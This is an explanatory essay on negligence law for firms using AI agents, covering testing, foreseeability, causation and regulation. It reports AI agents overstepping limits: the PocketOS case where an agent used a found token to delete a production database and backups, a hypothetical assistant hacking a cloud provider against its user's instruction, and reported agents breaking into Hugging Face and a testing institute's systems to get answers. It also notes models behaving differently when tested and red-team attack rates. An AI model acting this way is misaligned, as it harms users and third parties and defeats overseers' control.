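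A failure rate measured on a random sample of tasks doesn't predict how often an agent will fail under attack, because attackers choose inputs to make it fail. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, people tried to make 24 models misbehave. The most resistant model misbehaved in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. A rate of 0.3% would be excellent for ordinary stock orders. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of working, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A fraudster who wants the wholesale firm's agent to pay a false invoice can keep sending emails until one works, so the firm learns more from finding out what the agent could do if an attack succeeded than from measuring how often attacks fail.

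Finally, models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so a good result may partly reflect the test setting. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this, because they would all be wrong in the same direction. People on probation also behave better than usual, so employers keep watching them for a while afterwards. The firm can likewise compare the agent's error rate in the trial with its rate over the first few hundred real orders. If the agent made no mistakes in 300 test orders but makes 12 in the first 300 real ones, the trial differed from the real work in some way, and the firm has good reason to stop relying on the trial result even before it knows what the difference was.

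## Would a check have prevented the harm?

Suppose the wholesale firm never tested its ordering agent, and the agent orders 400 cases of yoghurt instead of 40. The firm was careless, but to win a claim for negligent selection, the supplier must also show that a proper check would have revealed the fault behind this order and led the firm to act. The firm could hardly argue that it would have ignored the result, because that would have been careless too.

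Civil courts decide this question on the balance of probabilities, so the supplier must show that the check had a better than even chance of revealing the fault. That is the chance that at least one test order goes wrong.

The firm places about 170 orders a month. A month's trial has an 82% chance of revealing a fault that affects one order in 100, but only a 16% chance if the fault affects one in 1,000. The chance is 50% if the fault affects about one in 245. A fault that rare still causes eight wrong orders a year, which cost the supplier about $24,000. But if it were any rarer, the firm could argue that a month's trial would probably have missed it.

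The supplier could reply that the firm should have run a longer test. An agent can work through all 2,000 of last year's orders in about two days, and a test of that size would probably reveal a fault as rare as one in 2,900. Whether skipping the check caused the loss therefore depends partly on how much testing the court thinks a reasonable firm would have done.

### Four kinds of failure

This arithmetic applies only to faults that occur at a steady rate in ordinary work. Agents also cause harm in ways that no number of practice orders would reveal.

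| Kind of failure | Checking before use | Limiting powers | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weakness at the task | Usually reveals it | Reduces the damage | Reveals it after some losses |
| Rare act out of keeping with the agent's record | Seldom reveals it | Helps most | Helps if someone can step in or undo the act |
| Excessive permissions | Reveals them if someone examines the agent's access | Removes the problem | Often too late |
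| Change after selection | Cannot reveal it | Reduces the damage | Helps most |

A weakness is "known" here if the principal knew about it or could have found out. Suppose the agent gets one in five half-pallet orders wrong. Ten half-pallet test orders would have an 89% chance of revealing the problem, and the firm could then leave those orders to the clerk. Failures caused by a known weakness are the easiest kind to fit into a claim for negligent selection.

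A check is much less likely to prevent harm from a rare act. An agent that has handled 10,000 orders properly may one day find a product sold out and break into the supplier's stock system to look for more. The firm could have tested the agent for months without seeing anything similar, just as an employer can hire a driver with a clean record who then does something reckless. But if the agent can reach only the supplier's order form, it has far fewer ways to break in.

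An agent may be good at its job but have excessive permissions, meaning access that the job doesn't need. Somebody can find this mistake without running any trial orders, by checking which accounts, files and passwords the agent can reach.

If the system provider replaces the model after the firm has chosen the agent, even a perfect check beforehand won't prevent the new model's errors. Suppose the new model gets 10% of orders wrong, or about four a week. A firm that reviews its returned goods weekly would notice after about four wrong orders, while one that reviews them monthly might send 17 before noticing. If a court thought weekly reviews were reasonable, the supplier could blame the missing reviews for 13 of those orders, worth $39,000, but not for the first four. The claim would be for careless supervision or retention. A working document attached to IMDA's discussion paper lists failing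 to monitor or test an agent periodically among the errors a deployer might make.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Real incidents often combine several of these failures. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software made by PocketOS, a car-rental software company. The founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Using a Railway access token it had found, the agent deleted the volume with a single command. The volume held both the live database and the backups.

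The next morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The latest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also keeps off-site backups in case of disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the restoration was apparently complete. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than it first appeared, though the rental businesses were still badly disrupted that Saturday.

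If one of them sued PocketOS for choosing its agent carelessly, PocketOS would have a fairly good defense. Crane stresses that the firm was using Anthropic's flagship model, which he calls the best the industry sells, with explicit safety rules in the project's settings. A firm that compared agents by reputation might well have bought the same one.

But Crane also lists earlier reports of Cursor ignoring instructions. In December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Crane cites these incidents as evidence against Cursor, but a rental business could also use them against PocketOS, which might have found them if it had searched before the deletion. The business would still have to show what PocketOS should have done differently. Another agent might have had the same weakness, so the sensible response would have been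 to stop relying on written rules and restrict what the agent could access.

The two companies disagree about how easy that was. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domain names, and Crane writes that nothing warned the firm that the token could also delete live data. He complains that every Railway token has complete access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's had the broadest access available, but he concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens as limiting which projects and environments someone can change, so one that could manage the live service's domain names might still have been able to delete its database.

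A check on the backups would probably have helped more. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". If someone at PocketOS had read that and kept a weekly copy with another provider, the firm would have had to reconstruct at most a week of bookings instead of three months. This check requires no knowledge of AI and would also have protected PocketOS from a careless employee.

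Monitoring could not have stopped the deletion, which took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the command had already run. Deletions through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used had no such delay. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added one. If it had been there in April, Crane would have had time to get the deletion undone.

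The agent's own explanation adds little. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so the explanation may not describe what happened inside the model. A court looking for the cause of the deletion would do better to start with the token and the record of commands.

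### Alice's assistant breaks in

PocketOS could at least have kept a separate backup. IMDA's paper presents a harder, hypothetical case in which it is difficult to find anyone who was careless.

Alice uses a general-purpose AI assistant from Company Y to run her daily errands. She gives it access to a document, stored with a cloud provider, Z, that lists her personal details and a credit card with a payment limit. With every task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant cannot open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get it. The attack prolongs the downtime and accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves.

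The assistant's written reasoning shows that it regarded the break-in as a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice. But Alice was asleep, and the class might fill up.

The group listed what each party could reasonably have done, without rating how much each measure would have helped.

| Party | Reasonable measures, in the group's view | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to follow instructions, add safeguards against illegal acts, disclose known gaps | Large if the training works, but nobody can guarantee that it will |
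| Provider of the browser tool | Possibly block websites known to be harmful | Small, because the tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | Test whether the agent disobeys or acts illegally, build in human oversight, disclose remaining risks | Large if software enforces the approval step |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, watch what it does | Small, because she did tell it, and she was asleep |
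| Z | Take industry-standard security measures, possibly block agents | Uncertain, because the agent got past standard security |

The customers whose documents leaked could only have chosen a different place to store them.

Alice's position matters for any duty that would cover ordinary people. The group proposed the standard of the "reasonable non-technical user" with people like her in mind, and doubted that such a user must watch an agent constantly. Dividing users into finer grades of expertise seemed unwieldy, but members noted that the law can adjust the standard to the person, as it does for executive and non-executive directors. Alice did rather well by the standard of a reasonable non-technical user, since many people would not have repeated the safety instruction for each task.

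Testing would not have helped her much. She could have tried the assistant on a few restaurant bookings, and it would probably have made them. The break-in happened only because the document was unavailable, Alice was asleep and the class was about to fill up. If the assistant does something like this once in 10,000 tasks, she would need about 6,900 trial tasks, or nearly two years at ten a day, to have an even chance of seeing it.

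It is also hard to prove whether anything Alice did made a difference. If the assistant's written reasoning is accurate, a better instruction would not have helped, because the assistant understood her instruction and overrode it. But the group warned that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. Company Y might argue that Alice's wording left too much to the assistant's judgement, and she would have trouble disproving that.

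The group concluded that the break-in could have happened even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. In that case, Z and its customers have no claim in negligence, however large their losses. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks more generally whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

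Reasonable care does not eliminate the risk from AI agents, but that is not a sufficient reason to abandon negligence, because it does not eliminate the risk from cars, dogs or surgery either. The law accepts that some victims of careful people go uncompensated. However, insurers have more than a century of experience with car accidents and can estimate how many accidents careful drivers will have. There is no comparable record for assistants that break into cloud providers, so anyone who defends a negligence rule for agents accepts an amount of uncompensated harm that nobody can yet estimate.

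### What somebody has to foresee

Alice might also argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. A duty of care requires only that some harm to the claimant was foreseeable. The claimant can recover a particular loss only if that type of harm was foreseeable, but the way it happened generally need not have been.

The IMDA paper traces this last rule to *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 decision of the House of Lords. Post Office workers had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The Post Office was liable because a child playing with a paraffin lamp may obviously get burned, even though nobody would have predicted an explosion.

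The result in Alice's case therefore depends on how a judge describes the type of harm. "Financial loss" is easy to foresee from an assistant that can use a credit card, but few people would expect "loss from a criminal attack on a data centre" from an assistant that books classes. The group thought it arguable that the hacking was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from daily errands, but admitted that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the method.

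Under English law, the method may still matter for another reason. The UKJT states that developers or deployers will probably be liable for autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted by Freshfields. This exception concerns the kind of *act*, not the kind of harm, and is used to decide whether a later event broke the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the loss. A judge who followed it might ask whether anyone could have expected an assistant to hack a server, even if some financial loss was predictable.

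The answer to that question changes as incidents accumulate. Porcaro (2026) writes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that OpenAI took nearly a week to trace the break-in to its own model. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had tried to breach the institute's testing infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible task. Developers can no longer easily argue that nobody expects an agent to break into a computer to finish a job. A court would probably expect less of Alice, who may never have heard of either incident.

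### Foreseeing the unexpected

The members of the Singapore group who considered unexpected behaviour foreseeable also suggested that anyone who develops, deploys or uses an agent might be taken to have accepted the risk. This view has some merit, because somebody decides how much freedom an agent has, for example by giving it a web browser, and can expect more surprises if they give it more freedom.

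Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, develops a more careful version of the argument under American law. In one of his examples, an agent scheduling a hospital's operations gives a heart patient low priority by mistake, and the patient dies. In another, an agent that controls a home's appliances turns on the stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. Abungu thinks it would be unfair for developers to escape liability by arguing that no one could have predicted the exact chain of events. He says the unpredictability is largely their own doing, because they often choose accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can understand and predict.

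Abungu would therefore have courts that are deciding whether a duty exists treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. Abungu relies on that later inquiry to exclude liability for outlandish harms. He builds on Gabriel Weil, who would relax the foreseeability requirement when courts decide remoteness, and on Herbosch, who thinks it is enough if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

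The argument made by the members in Singapore has no limit. If it is enough to foresee that "something unexpected" will happen, every harm is foreseeable and the requirement excludes nothing. By that standard, Alice would have foreseen the break-in at Z, but also a forged passport or a flooded basement. The argument also doesn't help a principal who wants to check an agent, because nobody can design a test for "something unexpected".

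Abungu avoids this problem by limiting his proposal to personal injury, so it would not help Z or the yoghurt supplier, who have lost only money. It also covers only developers, because it rests on design choices that Alice and the wholesale firm never made. But principals make choices too. If the firm gives its agent open access to the internet when the agent needs to reach only six suppliers, it makes more kinds of harm possible, and it could have worked out roughly which ones. An agent that can spend money can waste it, and one that can delete files can destroy records. It seems fair to treat a principal as foreseeing the kinds of harm made possible by the powers it grants, even if it could not have predicted when or why the agent would misuse those powers.

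Even under a generous rule on foreseeability, Z could win only by also showing that somebody was careless, and the group's difficulty was that perhaps nobody was.

### When several parties' faults combine

In other cases several parties are careless, and the claimant can't show that care by any one of them would have prevented the harm. The usual "but for" test might work well enough in the PocketOS case, though, because the data would have survived if either the token had been out of the agent's reach or Railway had delayed the deletion. A court that found both companies careless could therefore hold both responsible.

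The test fails when removing any single party's contribution would not have prevented the harm. English law then relaxes the test under the principle of "material contribution to damage", which courts have mostly used in cases about industrial disease and clinical negligence. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Supreme Court recently endorsed it as a more general principle.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the UKJT's example of two waste plants, one with human staff and the other with an AI system. The plants negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. If neither plant's waste would have been enough alone, the ordinary test already covers both, because removing either plant's waste would have kept the river below the threshold. The need for a different rule is clearer with three parties.

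Suppose three wholesalers each carelessly let an ordering agent query the same supplier's website 40 times a second, and the site crashes above 70 queries a second. No single agent could crash the site, but if any one were removed, the other two would still send 80 queries a second and crash it. Each wholesaler could truthfully argue that its own agent made no difference, so the supplier would lose against all three on the "but for" test. The material contribution principle could let the supplier recover damages, provided each wholesaler owed it a duty of care.

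The law firm Mills & Reeve distinguishes this from another exception, for defendants who increased the risk of injury. English courts developed it for workers who had breathed asbestos while working for several employers and could not prove which exposure had caused their cancer. The UKJT thinks this exception could also apply to AI where the "but for" test is impractical. It might suit a case in which two companies had each carelessly altered an agent and no expert could tell whose change made it misread an order. But courts have kept the exception narrow, and extending it from fatal disease to a mistaken order would be a considerable step.

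Both exceptions still require each defendant to have breached a duty, so they would not help Z if everyone took care. If a trial would have found nothing, material contribution also would not help a supplier whose only complaint is that the wholesale firm skipped it, because skipping it did not contribute to the loss.

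## What a reasonable check would consist of

A court can find that a principal skipped a reasonable check only if it can say what the check should have included, and for most AI agents nobody has written that down. Surveying is an exception. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out binding rules for members and firms that use AI and belong to the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body for people who value, inspect and manage land and buildings. The rules took effect worldwide on 9 March 2026. RICS considers them in disciplinary cases, and judges are likely to consider them too.

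### What surveyors already have to do

Suppose a small surveying firm wants an agent to read leases and draft the lease section of a valuation report. The standard applies because the agent's work has a material impact on the service, and the firm must record why it considers the impact material.

The surveyors who use the agent need a basic understanding of how such systems work and fail, and of the risks of error, bias and data misuse. RICS places this duty on individual members but assigns most of the preparatory work to the firm. Before using the agent, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool, and must consider the alternatives, the risk of errors and their consequences. A standing policy for all its lease work would be enough. The firm would in effect compare the agent with a junior surveyor, much as the wholesale firm should compare its agent with the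 clerk.

The firm must then send the supplier written questions and follow them up. The compulsory questions cover environmental impact, who took part in development, data law, permission to use personal data, the quality of the training data and the supplier's liability. Oddly, the firm does not have to ask how often the system gets things wrong, although it may.

If the supplier leaves something out, the firm has to work out what risk that creates and enter it in a risk register. For example, if the supplier won't say whether it trained the agent on Scottish leases, the firm would record how likely the agent is to misread one, how much harm that could do, and what it will do about it, such as having a surveyor read every Scottish lease. The firm must review the register at least once a quarter.

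The firm must also record how far anyone has tested the system in practice, but it does not have to run a test itself. It could comply by writing that no one has tested the system, though that record could count against it in a dispute with a client.

The standard deals with competence mainly after the agent has done the work. For each output that matters, someone has to write down the assumptions behind it, any concerns about its reliability, and whether the firm can reasonably use it. A named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for that use. If the output isn't usable, the firm has to tell the client in writing. If an agent produces many outputs, the firm can check random samples at regular intervals instead. If 2% of the outputs are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one wrong output.

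Checking a sample of the agent's work works well for draft reports, because a surveyor can read them before the client does. It works less well for stock orders sent at six in the morning, because the supplier may have loaded the lorry by the time the wholesale firm finds a bad order in its sample.

### What other authorities expect

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets out the main duties of deployers of "high-risk" AI, which includes software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained and competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers don't have to test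 whether the system itself can do the job, because the Act leaves that mainly to providers.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Stock ordering is in neither group, so a European wholesaler using AI for this would have only the Act's general duty to help its staff understand AI. The regulation also weakened that duty, so employers no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties.

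Singapore's advice on testing is much more detailed, though it is not binding. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing whether an agent completes the whole task, follows the organisation's policies, uses its tools correctly and handles errors. It says organisations should run the tests repeatedly, on varied data and in realistic conditions. It also says they should prefer limits enforced by software to limits written into the agent's instructions, and check that the limits hold. The wholesale firm could check its limits by telling the agent to order 400 cases in a test account and seeing whether the purchasing system refuses.

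One of the framework's case studies shows how a trial can reveal a problem that a supplier's general description of an agent would be unlikely to reveal. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. It often included personal details that the application did not need. From the record of its reasoning, it seems the agent sometimes treated those details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to pass on everything it received. The testers could then write a more specific instruction.

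The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that businesses are responsible for an agent's conduct just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. The CMA advises businesses to test an agent before deployment and have someone with suitable experience review its work regularly. If a supplier provides the agent, the business should check that the supplier has trained it to comply with consumer law. Businesses that break that law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and the guidance does not offer a careful check as a defence if the agent then does something illegal. The guidance covers dealings with consumers, so it would apply to a shop's refund agent but not to the yoghurt order.

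Banks have long had to test the statistical models they use. In April 2026 American regulators revised their guidance on the subject, which OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced to national banks. But the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Even for the models it covers, it is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, as Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) explains. Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks that use agents still have to meet the general expectations on managing risk. But the exclusion leaves them without an official account of what testing an agent involves.

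In May 2026 a California State Bar committee proposed stricter rules of professional conduct, which would require lawyers to verify every AI output, according to California Courts Newsroom's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reports that the committee revised its proposals in June and planned another round of public comment for August. Checking every output makes sense for a court filing, where one invented case can do a lot of harm. But if a clerk had to check every stock order, the wholesale firm would lose much of the time the agent saves.

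| Source | Status in December 2026 | Test of the agent before use | Oversight and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICS standard | Binding on members and regulated firms | Not required, but firms must record how much testing took place | Reliability decisions, samples, two registers |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required of deployers | Trained overseers, monitoring, logs |
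| Singapore framework | Guidance | Recommended in detail | Approval steps, monitoring, logs |
| CMA guidance | Guidance on binding consumer law | Expected | Regular human review, quick correction |
| US bank guidance on models | Guidance that excludes AI agents | None specified for agents | General risk management |
| California rules for lawyers | Proposed in May 2026 | Not required | Verification of every output |

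The binding rules mostly concern oversight and records, while the advice to test agents comes from non-binding guidance. This may be because a regulator can easily tell whether a firm kept a register, but would find it much harder to specify a fair test for every kind of work.

### How much testing is worth its cost

A well-known way to decide which precautions are reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Under the Hand formula, a person is careless if they omit a precaution when

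*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the right-hand side should be the expected harm that the precaution prevents.

Suppose the wholesale firm and a consumer buying groceries each have to choose between an agent that fails on 1% of orders and one that fails on 0.2%.

| | Wholesale firm | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a year | 2,000 | 50 |
| Cost of a wrong order | $3,000 | $30 |
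| Yearly cost at a 1% failure rate | $60,000 | $15 |
| Yearly cost at a 0.2% failure rate | $12,000 | $3 |
| Yearly saving from the better agent | $48,000 | $12 |
| Cost of 1,000 tests at $4 each | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Only the firm should run the tests. The consumer's $12 would pay for three tests, which have only a 3% chance of revealing any mistake by the worse agent.

The tests are worth less than $48,000 to the firm's supplier, because the firm might have chosen the better agent without them and might still choose the worse one after testing. If the firm gives each agent 500 test orders, the worse agent will make five mistakes on average and the better one will make one. The firm would then pick the better agent about 96% of the time, compared with 50% if it tossed a coin. That improvement is worth about $22,000 a year, more than five times the cost of the tests. A firm that placed fewer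 than about 370 such orders a year would not prevent enough harm in the first year to justify the 1,000 tests.

A firm can also use the formula to compare precautions. Suppose it can set a quantity limit in its purchasing system for $200, and the limit blocks half of the wrong orders. With the worse agent, the limit would save $30,000 a year, so the firm should set it before spending anything on tests. The tests would then be worth about $11,000 a year instead of $22,000, and the firm should still run them.

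### What the formula leaves out

The firm doesn't know the two failure rates before it tests the agents, so it can't use them to decide whether to test. It can instead test in stages. A first batch of 100 orders costs $400 and may show that an agent is too poor to consider further. The firm can then decide whether a larger trial is worthwhile.

Rare disasters are harder to test for. Suppose an agent might cause $10 million of damage by breaking into other companies' systems. If that happened once in 100,000 orders, the expected harm from 2,000 orders a year would be $200,000. If it happened once in 10 million, it would be $2,000. No trial a wholesaler could run would distinguish these rates, though they would justify very different precautions. For this kind of harm, checking which systems the agent can access is more useful than estimating how often it fails. IMDA similarly treats risk as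 a combination of likelihood and impact, and its factors include whether an agent can change data and whether its actions are reversible.

The formula also leaves out who bears the loss, so $3,000 counts as the same harm whether a supermarket chain or a small dairy loses it. And some harms have no obvious price. If a hiring agent rejects someone because of their race, that person has suffered a wrong even if they find a better-paid job the following week.

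Finally, the formula helps to decide only whether a principal was careless, not whether it owed anyone a duty of care.

### A check for four kinds of principal

A graded duty could combine existing rules with a few additions. The four principals here are a consumer with a shopping agent, the wholesale firm, a surveyor, and a large European bank whose agent helps assess loan applications. R marks a binding rule, G marks official guidance, and P marks a proposal. The bank's binding duties start in December 2027.

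| | Consumer | Small firm | Professional | Large regulated firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the task | Choose an agent made for shopping (P) | Compare it with the clerk (P) | Assess in writing whether AI is the best tool (R) | Use it as the provider instructs (R) |
| Evidence from the supplier | Read a short list of its limits (P) | Ask about its abilities and data handling (G), and its error rate (P) | Send written questions and record any gaps (R) | Obtain independent test results (P) |
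| Own trial | None (P) | Test on past orders (G), including unusual ones | Record how much testing took place (R), and test on finished jobs (P) | Run repeated tests on varied cases (G) |
| Limits on spending and access | Set a spending cap and approve large purchases (P) | Enforce limits through software (G) | Keep confidential data out unless those affected consent and the risk is acceptable (R) | Give each agent its own identity and minimal access (G) |
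| Monitoring | Read order confirmations (P) | Review returned goods weekly (P) | Judge each important output, or sample a high volume (R) | Assign trained overseers (R) |
| Events that call for a new check | The agent asks for new powers (P) | A new model, new tools or a run of errors (G) | The review date in the register (R) | A new model (G), or signs of serious risk (R) |
| Records | None (P) | One page on the trial and the limits (P) | Two registers and reliability decisions (R) | Logs for at least six months (R) |

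The consumer's check would take a few minutes and mostly involve setting limits on what the agent may do, because a consumer can set a $150 cap without understanding language models. But people may not look for the setting, so the provider should switch on a cap and a confirmation step by default. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes early shopping agents that search, compare and start simple actions with the user's confirmation. It also warns that people who delegate more may become less able to notice mistakes. A consumer who approves 50 correct baskets in a row will probably not read the next one very carefully, so the agent should ask only about unusual purchases. Ashurst describes a CMA case study in which an agent that switches a household's suppliers asks for confirmation before high-risk actions and logs what it did. With a log like that, the consumer needn't keep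 records.

The wholesale firm should do more, because a supplier bears the cost of the agent's mistakes. It could start by testing the agent on 300 past orders, which would cost $1,200. If the agent got them all right, that would suggest an error rate below about 1%. The firm should also test some half-pallets and other awkward orders, and give the clerk any type of order that the agent handles badly.

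The firm could also give the agent different powers for different orders. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, did this with its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The wholesale firm could let its agent send repeat orders within the usual quantities, have the clerk approve the first order from a new supplier, and keep the agent away from long-term contracts. It could also start with one supplier for a few weeks, so an early fault affects fewer people.

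For the surveyor, the main addition to the existing standard would be a short trial. The firm could have the agent summarise 30 leases that its surveyors have already read, and compare the results. Finding no errors would not rule out an error rate of 10%, so the surveyors would still have to judge each summary. But the trial would give them some idea of what to look for, such as break clauses that the agent tends to miss. The compulsory questions should also cover the supplier's error rate on similar leases. Since the UKJT expects skipped due diligence to count against a professional, a surveyor who makes these checks also gains some protection.

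The bank needs to test its controls as well as the agent. In another of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments would reveal information to staff who weren't allowed to see it. The testers used seven accounts across several areas of the business and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas that an account could not access. They also gave the agent partly correct details to see whether it would fill in the rest. A bank could test in the same way whether a branch employee can get the agent to reveal another customer's income.

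A large firm must also check the people who check the agent. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take. A loan officer who approves 200 recommendations in an hour and rejects none is not really reviewing them. The firm's records should be difficult to alter, because they may be the only way to find out what happened, as with the supposedly runaway systems that Ferguson described.

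When the supplier changes the model, the surveyor can repeat the test on the 30 leases, and the wholesale firm can rerun its old test orders. IMDA recommends a light review for a small change in an agent's instructions and a full one for a new model or greater autonomy. Customers can't do these reviews unless they know about the changes, so a firm should ask for a contract that requires the supplier to tell it about them.

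### Paperwork and small firms

The surveyors' standard partly supports the complaint that checks turn into paperwork. A firm has to produce a suitability assessment, a register of systems, a risk register, a policy on responsible use and a record of its questions to suppliers, and it could do all of this before anyone had tried the agent on a lease. The reliability decisions are more useful because they make a surveyor look at real work, but a busy firm could still reuse the same paragraph for every report.

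Large firms can also spread the cost of this work over more people. Suppose each quarterly review of the risk register takes three hours at $100 an hour. That comes to $1,200 a year, or $600 per surveyor in a practice of two. At a firm with 300 surveyors, even if each review takes ten times as long, the annual cost is only $40 per surveyor.

European legislators accepted part of this objection. In their July regulation, they acknowledged that the AI Act was more burdensome than expected. They softened the duty on staff knowledge, partly because of data indicating that strict obligations added to the burden, particularly for smaller companies. They also told the EU's AI Office to prepare a questionnaire that would simplify one of the assessments required of some deployers.

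But small firms' lack of paperwork sometimes reflects a lack of checking. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes a common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job" among the deployers of high-risk AI whom its author prepares for the Act. Many could not show how they used, monitored or logged their systems. The author's work may incline them to see gaps, but a firm that thinks the vendor does all the checking is unlikely to find the faults that come from its own data and settings.

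One remedy is to ask firms for fewer documents and more test results. The wholesale firm's single page could state which orders it tested, what the agent got wrong, what limits the firm set and when it will check again. A supplier's lawyer could learn more from that page than from a 40-page policy on responsible AI. The page would also be harder to copy from another company, because it would have to include the firm's own orders. Courts would have to accept that such a page can be enough, or firms will write the 40 pages anyway to be safe.

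Firms could also share the work of testing. A trade association could keep a set of difficult test orders, and a provider could run them for all its customers whenever it changed the model. Each wholesaler would then need to test only its own products and settings. This would help small firms most, because large ones can already afford to write their own tests. The association would need to replace some of the test orders regularly, because a provider could train its agent on a fixed set.

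The amount of checking should also depend on the agent's powers, not the size of the firm. A company with 5,000 employees may use an agent only to summarise internal meetings, while a two-person property business may let one transfer clients' deposits. Exempting small firms would free the property business from checking, although its clients have far more to lose. The business could avoid most of the cost of checking by having one of its owners approve every transfer.
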